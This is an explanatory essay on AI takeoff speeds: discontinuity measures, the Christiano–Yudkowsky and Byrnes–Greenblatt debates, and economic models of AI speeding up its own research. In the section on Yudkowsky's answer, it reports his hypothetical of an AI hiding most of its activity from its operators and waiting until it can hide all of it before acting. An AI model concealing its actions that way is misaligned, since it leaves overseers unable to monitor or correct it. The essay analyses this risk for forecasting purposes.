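# Sudden jumps in AI capability: can they be ruled out, and could a lead be closed?

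## What counts as a sudden jump

Researchers track the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) by testing each new model and drawing a trend through the results. The trend usually covers frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies, governments and safety researchers use it to judge what AI systems will be able to do in one year or in five, and their plans assume that capability will stay close to the trend. A breakthrough, such as a new training method, could make capability rise far faster than past trends would predict. This is popularly called hockey-stick growth, after a curve that rises steadily and then turns sharply upward.

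The dispute over whether AI will develop this way is older than today's models. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued it out before thousands of blog readers, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Hanson expected a gradual affair like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which each invention gave people a starting point for the next. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own algorithms would either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate out of sight, and that steady growth between those outcomes was unlikely. The answer bears on who might end up in control. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, connects a large jump with one party gaining a decisive advantage over all others,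 and with a single moment of deployment on which a great deal would depend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.)

### Three curves under one name

"Hockey stick" can describe at least three different patterns. In a one-time step, capability jumps once and then grows at its old pace. For example, an index that has been rising by 15 points a year might gain 20 points in a single release and then go back to rising by 15 a year. Everyone who reads the results sees the step on the day it happens.

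A lasting change of rate has no such day. Suppose that no single release stands out, but the index begins to rise by 45 points a year and keeps doing so. After eight months it is 20 points above the old trend, the same gain as from the step, and the gap then grows by another 30 points every year. The change of rate is less conspicuous than the step but has the larger effect, and in its first months an analyst could easily mistake it for noise. A step and a change of rate can also occur together. The Egyptian pyramids overtook all earlier structures within about a century, but Grace (2020) judged that a change in the growth rate was more basic than the apparent leap, and called this common.

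Hyperbolic growth, the remaining shape, has no break. In exponential growth the rate is proportional to the level, dy/dt = ky, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises more than proportionally. The simplest case is dy/dt = ky², whose solution, y = 1/(k(T − t)), goes to infinity as t approaches the finite date T. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 16 years, the next take 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the whole infinite series fits into 32 years. Some limit must stop real growth before it reaches infinity, but the same rule holds until then. In this example, the level rises from 1 to 4 over the first 24 years. Someone who then projected the latest doubling time forward would expect a level of about 7 in year 31, when the actual level would be 32.

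Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the best-known advocate of the gradual view. After he published an essay on the subject in 2018, a reader on an online forum asked whether he saw a strong distinction between discontinuous growth and hyperbolic growth in capability, which curves upward like a hockey stick. The difference did not look large to the reader, who suspected that a system able to learn anything it chose, and to design better AI, would lead to something other than a merely accelerating economy. Christiano did not see why it would. He answered that future systems would learn radically faster than present ones, but that both the speed of learning and the complexity of what they learned could increase gradually. In the same discussion he asked what people meant by a transition "measured in years", and whether a transition in which the economy doubles in 16 years, then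 8, then 4, then 2 takes decades or years.

The distinction matters more to a forecaster than to someone living through the event. A forecaster who has fitted the right hyperbola has some warning, while a step gives none. But the right hyperbola is hard to identify early, because an exponential fits the first few points nearly as well. AI Impacts acknowledges that AI improving AI would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each round of improvement would be only a little faster than the last, but that people would experience something very similar if the rate rose quickly enough.

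Whether progress is "continuous" depends on how closely one looks. The forum essay *continuous takeoff is a bad name* models both camps' expectations as Poisson processes, in which separate insights arrive at random moments at some average rate. In this model, Christiano expects frequent, small insights, and Yudkowsky expects rare, large ones. Both therefore expect progress in steps, but they disagree about how large the steps are and how often they come, which calls for a scale of measurement.

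### Three things to measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. A statistical fit assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, and the gap between the two determines the model's expected score on that benchmark. The index can therefore compare old and new models even when they have few tests in common. Its scale is arbitrary, so a ten-point increase does not mean a ten per cent increase in capability.

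Time horizon uses a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. A model with a horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may well finish them faster, because the hours measure the difficulty of the task rather than the model's speed.

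Effective compute measures what goes into a model. It is the amount of computation spent on training, multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and a new method makes each unit three times as effective, effective compute rises thirtyfold. An algorithmic breakthrough would raise effective compute immediately, but a jump in effective compute need not produce an equal jump in ability, as measured by the ECI or time horizon.

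### The size of a jump, in years

Jumps measured in points, hours or units of computation can't be compared directly, so AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies, converts each jump into years. It takes the past rate of progress, calculates how many years the new advance would have taken at that rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed since the previous data point. In the study's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. It adds the label "robust" when the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to lie clearly outside any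 plausible continuation.

The same calculation works for AI. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, close to the pace Epoch AI has reported for the ECI since 2024, and a developer releases a model 20 points above a record set two months earlier. The trend would have added 2.5 points in that time, so the model exceeds it by 17.5 points, or about 1.2 years of progress. A ten-year discontinuity would require an excess of 150 points. The ECI rose by only about 41 points between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. If one release had made that whole gain overnight, the discontinuity would have been less than three years, well short of what AI Impacts calls moderate.

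Time horizon gives an even stranger result because it grows by doubling. If it doubled every six months, to use a round number, a model that quadrupled the previous record would be a year ahead of trend. A model ten years ahead would need twenty doublings, a factor of about a million. If the previous record was one hour, that model would handle tasks that take a skilled person about 500 years of full-time work.

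A jump in AI can therefore matter enormously and still be small by this measure. The measure divides the size of a jump by the past rate of progress, so the faster a field already moves, the larger a jump must be to count. Thresholds of ten and a hundred years suit ships and bridges, whose records moved slowly. In AI, a discontinuity of one or two years deserves attention, since it would give its owner in a day what rivals had expected to spend a year or two building.

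The measure has other weaknesses that affect what anyone can conclude from it:

- It barely registers a change of rate. If the index in the example triples its pace to 45 points a year, with a new record every two months, each release exceeds the old trend by a mere four months.
- It depends on which curve the analyst fits. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expected ships to grow exponentially, AI Impacts found, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic trend.
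- It has no answer for abilities that start from nothing. The first unit of any new product is infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts sets such cases aside and looks for an effect on some broader measure that already had a history.

AI Impacts defends that last choice by arguing that an important novelty would nearly always affect a broader measure too. This is reasonable for most products, but less reassuring when the novelty is an ability nobody had thought to test.

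### Inside the laboratory, in public, in the economy

The staff of an AI company see results before anyone else does, so a jump inside a laboratory may not be visible outside it. A developer whose internal model leaps 20 points ahead could release the gain in four steps of 5 points, one every four months, and outsiders would see a straight line rising 15 points a year. Competition may make such a slow schedule unlikely, but a smooth public record is still weaker evidence of steady progress inside laboratories than it appears to be. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the use of AI to speed up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They judge that the companies are best placed to track it, since outsiders would have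 to infer it from far less reliable signs.

The economy adds a further delay, and sometimes its growth bends sharply upward even when AI's growth is steady. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, another forum essay, divides output into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. In an invented example, AI accounts for 1 per cent of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output grows by 4 per cent in the first year and by 24 per cent in the sixth, although neither part's growth rate has changed. A chart of total output would show a sudden upturn, even though the AI sector alone would follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

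Much of the literature calls the whole transition a "takeoff", a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom meant the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), he classified takeoffs by duration, with a slow one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Duration doesn't measure how far progress rises above a trend. A moderate takeoff of two years might follow a hyperbola drawn in advance, and a step of 20 points might not lead to a takeoff at all.

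Later definitions used measurable quantities. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Successive doublings that take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years would count as slow, though only seven years separate the start of the four-year doubling from the end of the one-year doubling. "Slow" in this debate often describes change that most people would find alarmingly fast. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, instead defined takeoff speed by how long AI would need to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. This definition counts what AI could readily do, given enough running copies, whether or not employers had adopted it. A takeoff could therefore be fast by this definition and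 slow by Christiano's.

### What it would take to rule one out

Strictly, ruling something out means showing that it is impossible. No evidence shows this for a sudden jump in AI capability. The idea contains no contradiction, and the next data point could land far above the trend however much past data we have.

In the more useful, practical sense, a possibility is ruled out when it is improbable enough to ignore, given what is at stake. For example, if a precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 1,000, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss exceeds 0.1 per cent. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where governments prepare thoroughly for a conflict over Taiwan or a major terrorist attack even if they consider the event unlikely.

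Past releases alone cannot show that the probability is that low. Suppose that 40 successive record-setting models had all stayed close to the trend. If each release had the same independent chance p of a jump, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^40, which stays above 5 per cent for any p up to about 7 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a run of 40 releases without a jump is therefore compatible with a jump in one release out of fourteen. The calculation also assumes that the next release comes from the same process as the earlier ones, and a breakthrough would change that process. To justify a much lower figure, an analyst would need a reason to think that AI progress cannot happen in leaps, or a far longer record from other technologies.

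## Arguments that one breakthrough could cause a jump

People who expect a jump have given four main reasons. In each, something stays out of reach for years and then delivers most of its value at once. AI Impacts reviewed versions of all four and found none convincing, though it called the question open. All four concern a discovery that nobody has made yet, so a critic has to find a weak premise to dismiss them.

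### A single undiscovered algorithm

Researchers can find a simple idea in a few steps, perhaps in one. If the idea is also valuable, each of those steps brings a large gain. So if intelligence rests on a simple and valuable idea that nobody has found, whoever finds it will cause a jump in AI capability.

Nearly all the disagreement is about whether intelligence is that simple. AI Impacts lists several grounds for thinking it is. Evolution reached human intelligence fairly quickly. A large class of intellectual work may require few mental moves beyond those used in the board game Go. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI, might even be the simple idea. But if it is, the discovery has already been made, and the main task left is to supply enough hardware, which would normally mean steady progress.

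The best reply comes from AI Impacts, which argues that simplicity alone cannot make a jump likely, because simple inventions are common and large discontinuities are rare. A defender could answer that intelligence is simpler, relative to its value, than any earlier invention. That may be true, but nobody has yet seen the algorithm this claim describes.

### Humans and other apes

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and share most of their design, yet humans have gained vastly more power over their surroundings. A small change in the design of a mind can therefore enormously increase its abilities, and AI researchers might find such a change.

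Yudkowsky has long relied on the case of human evolution, and he defended it in an online exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so whatever separates humans from chimpanzees must be a modest addition to an ape's brain. In his view, selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals happened to produce minds that could later build a nuclear plant, although no ancestor had needed to.

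Christiano (2018) had already replied, in *Takeoff speeds*, that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science or run an economy. Selection steadily improves the trait it selects for, but other traits can change abruptly as by-products. AI developers select for usefulness, so usefulness should rise much more smoothly in AI than it did among apes. Humans are also better than chimpanzees at the tasks evolution shaped chimpanzees for, but by a much smaller margin.

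*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this reply into two claims. One is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured the ability to accumulate culture all along. The other is that AI developers will keep working on whatever makes their systems more capable. A comment under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* argues that developers' aims matter more than their skill. The commenter would expect continuous progress even if developers searched as blindly as evolution, so long as they judged each system by its usefulness.

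A further reply, made in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, is that culture released a hidden resource, larger by a factor of about a billion, and that AI has nothing comparable. Once people could pass on what they had learned, most of it no longer died with them, and each generation could build on the one before. AI developers discard most of the computation that went into earlier models, but each leading model uses several times as much as the last. If each used four times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much as the newest one, so recovering that work would add little.

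Yudkowsky responds that an explanation of evolution's jump does not show that developers will follow a smooth path, and he calls the inference an argument from ignorance. He maintains that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it showed that small changes with very wide effects exist and that a blind search can find one. Some years earlier, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed a more exact way to argue about this, in which each side would write down a return curve, which relates investment in cognition to the gain it brings, and state which curves the historical evidence excludes.

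Yudkowsky's *New report*, which announced the paper, treats the growth of hominid brains as evidence that extra brain size brought rising returns in fitness, presumably because the wiring had improved, and not as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with size. The ape case is good evidence that a steep stretch of the curve exists somewhere, but it gives little idea of how likely AI developers are to reach such a stretch suddenly.

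### The last missing part

Some systems do nothing useful until every essential part is in place. If general intelligence is one of them, researchers could assemble all but one of its parts with little visible effect, and adding the last part would produce the whole ability at once.

A recent version of the argument starts from large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They already have far broader knowledge than any person, and they work faster. They may lack only one ability, such as continuing to learn deeply from experience after training, as an employee learns a job. The first system with that ability would also have all the advantages of its predecessors from its first day.

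One objection to the missing-part argument is that evolution proceeds by small local changes that spread because they help. The algorithm of the human brain must therefore consist of many innovations that were useful separately, which is hard to reconcile with an all-or-nothing design. Defenders of the argument reply with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines that all ran, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the final piece is in. Researchers who borrow mechanisms from the brain could be in that position, even though evolution never was.

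With that answer, the argument can still hold, but only if researchers copy parts in an unlucky order and can't test them in other combinations. A part can also work badly before it works well. The first AI that learns on the job may learn slowly and forget a lot, in which case it would improve on earlier models by an ordinary amount. AI Impacts adds that humans are general intelligences that fall far short of the ideal, so inferior versions are clearly possible.

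### Hardware built for weaker methods

Developers build data centres to run the methods they have. If someone discovered a method that got much more from the same chips, they could apply it to all the available hardware at once, without waiting years for factories to produce more. Even a modest insight could cause a large rise in the size, speed and number of capable systems. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined a working artificial brain whose makers enlarge it a hundredfold by using a hundred times as many processors.

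Better algorithms can have effects on this scale. A crude way to sort a list compares every item with every other, so a list of a million items takes about a trillion comparisons. A good method needs about 20 million, which is about 50,000 times fewer, and the advantage grows with the length of the list. A reader of *Takeoff speeds* suggested that AI might be solving some crucial problem in a similarly crude way. Christiano answered that he knew of no such improvements with a significant economic impact, and that if they were common, his view would probably change a lot.

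However, abundant hardware does not create a jump by itself. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which can spread to millions of machines immediately but replaces a slightly worse player on each. Making many copies matters only if the thing copied is already much better than its predecessor. And if extra hardware brought exceptional gains with existing methods, developers would already be using as much as they could get.

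Spare hardware can thus make a jump larger, but only if someone finds an undiscovered algorithm or a missing part. The four arguments overlap too much to count as separate chances of a jump, because most of them fail if intelligence turns out to require a long series of modest improvements.

### Christiano's general reply

Christiano does not rest his case on separate answers to each argument. He offers one line of reasoning that would cover nearly any technology:

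1. Before people can build something that works extremely well, they can usually build something that works slightly less well.
2. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be enormously valuable, with economic and military effects almost as great.
3. People who stand to gain from it will pay for it as soon as it becomes possible.
4. The extremely powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems have already transformed, and it will be only modestly better than they are.

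He puts the third step in financial terms. If a company can raise a sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI that would only transform it. That investor would have earned extraordinary profits for six months. Anyone who believes in a jump must explain why nobody made the earlier investment.

By the same reasoning, jumps should occur in fields where few people have invested, because easy improvements remain and a well-funded newcomer can make many of them at once. Christiano applied this to AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. Single programmers had once written Go programs, but a large team built AlphaGo, and he expected most of the sudden progress to disappear in a plot of playing strength against research spending. Powerful AI would instead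 have to surpass an industry that had already spent trillions, leaving few easy improvements for a latecomer.

The same argument applies to generality. If the ability to learn anything is so useful, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early. The first general systems should then be weak and improve from there.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse predecessor nearly always exists, but he doubts that it has nearly as much effect. He pointed out that the first nuclear reactor had an almost critical predecessor an hour earlier. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. At a factor of 0.999, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 370 after a thousand generations, and the reaction dies out. At 1.001, which is only 0.2 per cent higher, they grow to about 2,700 over the same number of generations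 and keep multiplying.

Yudkowsky and Christiano come closest to addressing the same question when they discuss what kind of process AI development is. Yudkowsky agrees that some processes, including world output, return to their trend after shocks. He expects world output to stay on trend until powerful AI abruptly ends that trend. Christiano's reasoning describes a competitive industry in which many small improvements add up. Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't apply to every physical or cognitive threshold, and that an AI may need to cross only one.

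He also disputes that an AI's effects grow steadily with its ability. An AI that can conceal 95 per cent of its activity from its operators has reason to wait until it can conceal all of it before acting. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because regulatory approval and manufacturing already take up nearly all the time. Weak AI may therefore have small economic effects until some system can bypass those obstacles. The first general AI, however crude its reasoning, might also have skills that no early human had, such as writing computer code, and its owners could quickly give it a hundred times more computation.

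His examples vary in strength. He asked where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and had a tenth of its transactions. In markets where users gather around one supplier, a small advantage in quality can determine which supplier wins, so these cases show that rewards can be uneven, but not that the technology jumped. The reactor is a better example because its jump is physical. But that jump happens because one number controls the whole reaction, and nobody has shown that a single number controls general intelligence in that way.

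Christiano's reply also has a gap, because it relies on people responding to incentives. He told Yudkowsky that a sudden takeoff would become very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. A smooth path therefore requires investors to recognise the opportunity and be able to take it.

### Byrnes and the thirty person-years

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain algorithms might inform AI, presented the most detailed recent case for a jump. By then, most people working on AI safety expected language models to improve fairly continuously until they surpassed humans. Byrnes expects them to stall, and thinks a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every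 field.

Byrnes expects that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the new approach's first impressive result from superintelligence. Thirty people could finish that in a year. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same year, put the corresponding gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes allows zero to two calendar years for the approach to go from looking irrelevant to reaching superintelligence, and he does not rule out a single training run passing both milestones in the same week.

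Part of Byrnes's case is the single-algorithm argument, supported by evidence from anatomy. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and the instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a small genome. People invented farming, science and computers with that same brain design, unmodified. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody yet understands. He answers the objection that someone would have found it by now by pointing to simple ideas that arrived late, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He concedes that such delays are rare where the possible profits are extreme.

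The more original part of his argument is about why the impressive stage should come so late. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, keeps them from going far beyond existing human knowledge. An AI that learns as a brain does has to start from nothing, and almost any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from doing any useful intellectual work. A new approach will also attract little attention or money until it does something language models can't, so most of the research would happen while it still looked like a curiosity.

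Byrnes also expects the new algorithm to need very little computation. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a system with human-level ability at human speed, and could also train one from scratch. If he is right, the world's data centres already contain far more hardware than the algorithm needs. His scenario doesn't depend on AI improving its own design, which he thinks would only shorten an already brief transition.

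### What the 3 per cent covers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the most substantial reply. He objected that even a simple core can take a long time to find. The core of a modern language model could be explained in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to get there. He also expects people to build weak versions of the new approach first and combine them with language models, which would blend its gains into existing trends. And he thinks the first successes will need huge computing clusters, so that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much larger machine would have automated big parts of AI research.

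The two also disagreed about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and other board games by playing against itself. Byrnes cited it as an example of a program that took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Greenblatt calculated that the second stage would require roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation if developers tuned the program properly at each scale. Go and chess programs in general also took many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes replied that older Go programs correspond to language models and AlphaZero to the new approach. Greenblatt answered that, if so, language models would automate a large share of human work before the new approach overtook them, which is far from the unprepared world Byrnes describes.

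Greenblatt's reply gave probabilities for several different events. He gave a 3 per cent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. That figure counts only cases where no larger group has yet built powerful AI and other groups are not deliberately holding back. Byrnes allows up to two years, so much of his scenario falls outside that estimate.

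Greenblatt also considered sudden jumps from any cause, using a threshold of two years of overall AI progress, which he equated with perhaps 400 times as much effective compute. At the recent pace, two years of progress would be about 30 points on the ECI, nearly three quarters of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. He called such a jump plausible but unlikely, with a probability of about 10 per cent before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20 per cent at any time before AI becomes vastly superhuman. These estimates are several times his 3 per cent figure, so that figure alone overstates his confidence in smooth progress.

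He did think events had counted against the older picture, in which a small team sets off a sudden explosion in capability. That picture gave no reason to expect the huge investment that earlier, weaker AI had attracted. He judged this evidence to count against it by about two to one, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to about 33 per cent, and one of 90 per cent to about 82 per cent.

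### Reasoning models as a test

Reasoning models are a recent breakthrough against which to check the claim that breakthroughs arrive first in weak versions. They are language models trained, largely by rewarding correct answers, to work through a problem at length before they reply. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. According to a participant in the 2025 debates, the company already had a prototype of the method about ten months earlier, in November 2023. The participant considered reasoning models arguably the largest publicly known advance of the preceding year and a half, and saw their arrival as very continuous.

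This fits Christiano's account well. OpenAI had a prototype before it had a finished method, and developers generally try new ideas on small models before they pay for large ones. But the prototype was internal, so outsiders could not watch it improve during those ten months.

The case of reasoning models is a weaker test of Byrnes's position. These models extend language models, so they could use existing data, software and hardware from the start, and they blended into the old trend almost automatically. Byrnes expects a successor that learns in another way and gains little or nothing from imitation. Ten months is also well within his limit of two years. The example shows that one important idea passed through a weak stage, but it doesn't show how quickly a less familiar idea would do so.

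### How many insights remain

Neither side claims to have proved the other's scenario impossible. Yudkowsky described his scenarios as "non-ruled-out models", which he used to show that Christiano's conclusion does not follow from Christiano's premises. Astral Codex Ten reported after the debate that Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress, still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff. In a separate discussion, he put 10 to 20 per cent on the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines. These probabilities are high enough to matter for planning.

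Much of their disagreement comes from different guesses about how many distinct insights still lie between present systems and superintelligence. In a TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that it would take zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the 2017 neural network design on which language models run. Suppose the remaining distance equals ten years of progress at the current pace. If it takes fifty equal insights, each brings about ten weeks of progress, and nobody notices a jump. If it takes two, each brings five years of progress. If it takes none, only more computation and refinement remain, and the single-algorithm argument no longer applies.

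The number of insights matters less, though, if one of them supplies most of the gain. The history of the transformer is limited evidence against this. Researchers had introduced its main mechanism before the 2017 transformer paper, and Epoch AI estimates that the design accounts for 23 per cent of the improvement in language-model algorithms since then. Smaller advances together contributed more than three times as much. But past insights may not show how large the next one will be, which is what the two sides dispute.

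## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

AI capability could also start rising sharply without any large insight, if ordinary insights came faster and faster. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could keep speeding itself up. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Economists have since modeled the idea with equations, and Good's conclusion does not necessarily follow from them. Each improvement adds research capacity but usually leaves harder problems to solve, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

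### The feedback equation

The standard model adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets from a given amount of hardware. Then

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

where R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress about 62 per cent faster, not 100 per cent. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate that the same effort can achieve by 29 per cent.

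While people do the research, R depends mainly on hiring. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. With units in which both start at 1, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth continues but slows down.

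The same condition can be stated using the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.4, doubling effort makes efficiency double 1.4 times, so the AI workforce becomes 2.6 times as large, which is more than the next doubling of effort requires. If r is 0.6, the workforce becomes only 1.5 times as large, and each round of progress takes longer than the last.

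### Three futures with nearly the same first year

Suppose that growth starts at 1 per year, a rate that would multiply efficiency by 2.72 in a year if it stayed constant. Set β at 0.5 and let λ be 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. Efficiency, starting from 1, then develops as follows:

| Time | λ − β = +0.2 (r = 1.4) | λ − β = 0 (r = 1) | λ − β = −0.2 (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
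| 1 year | 3.05 | 2.72 | 2.49 |
| 2 years | 12.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 years | 98 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 4 years | about 3,100 | 55 | 19 |

After one year, the fastest curve is only 23 per cent above the slowest. After four years it is about 165 times as high, and it would reach infinity at the end of the fifth year if nothing stopped it.

The starting rate in this example is close to the real one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give most weight to an Epoch AI analysis in which the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so efficiency may have grown anywhere from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. All three futures fit within that range after one year and still do after three, when their average growth rates have been 1.53, 1 and 0.78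 per year. In the same units, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.7.

Nobody can rule out a sharp acceleration in advance, and a central reason is that most of it may already have happened by the time the three futures are easy to tell apart.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold at r = 1 as a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. The effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration shows up in the data, and progress can be fast while it is still below 1 because companies hire more people and buy more chips. The speed of current progress is therefore weak evidence about whether the threshold has been crossed.

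### Estimates of r

In a study for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson considered what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research while hardware stayed fixed. They called a self-sustaining acceleration under those conditions a software intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson expect a large speed-up at the start, before r has any effect. Once a frontier model is trained, the same hardware can run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. As a rough guess, so many automated researchers might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. Progress then keeps accelerating if r is above 1, while the speed-up fades if r is below 1. The initial speed-up could also be small, because the first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds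 of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then equal only a few thousand experts.

Researchers estimate r from periods in which efficiency grew at a steady rate. Growth stays steady only when rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, and r then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure. Eth and Davidson collected doubling times for efficiency that ranged from 25 days for a program that plays the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. Outside AI, nearly half of the algorithm classes in one survey had barely improved in decades. For language models, Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

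Others have measured r in single fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used language models and computer vision, and Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also relied on computer vision. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, brought the results together:

| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
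|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Every range extends above 1, and three of the five also extend below it. The chess estimate is the least favourable to an explosion, but its standard error is 0.15, so taken at face value it still leaves about a 13 per cent chance that r exceeds 1 in chess. Nobody knows how well results from chess programs apply to language models, but none of these figures would justify treating the chance that r exceeds 1 as negligible.

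However, an r above 1 matters little if software is already close to the best that the hardware allows, so Davidson and Houlden included the distance to that limit in their model. In the worked example, if only a tenfold gain in efficiency remained, the accelerating curve would reach the limit in 1.8 years and the slowing curve in 2.9, so the acceleration would hardly produce a sudden jump. If a millionfold gain remained, the times would be 4.7 years and 74 years.

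### When labour cannot replace compute

The basic equation assumes that more AI researchers always mean more research. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. If the stock of chips is fixed, a growing number of automated researchers must share it.

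Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula for the output that a mix of inputs yields. With labour L and computing power for experiments E, a common form is

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), says how easily one input can replace the other. Start with L and E both at 1, keep E fixed, and increase labour a hundredfold:

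- With σ = 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. As labour grows further, effort becomes nearly proportional to it, so the condition for acceleration remains r > 1.
- With σ = 1, where the formula becomes √(L·E), effort rises tenfold. Only half of the growth in labour carries through, and r would have to exceed 2.
- With σ = 0.5, effort does not even double. A millionfold increase in labour would bring it no higher than 2, and the loop would die out whatever the value of r.

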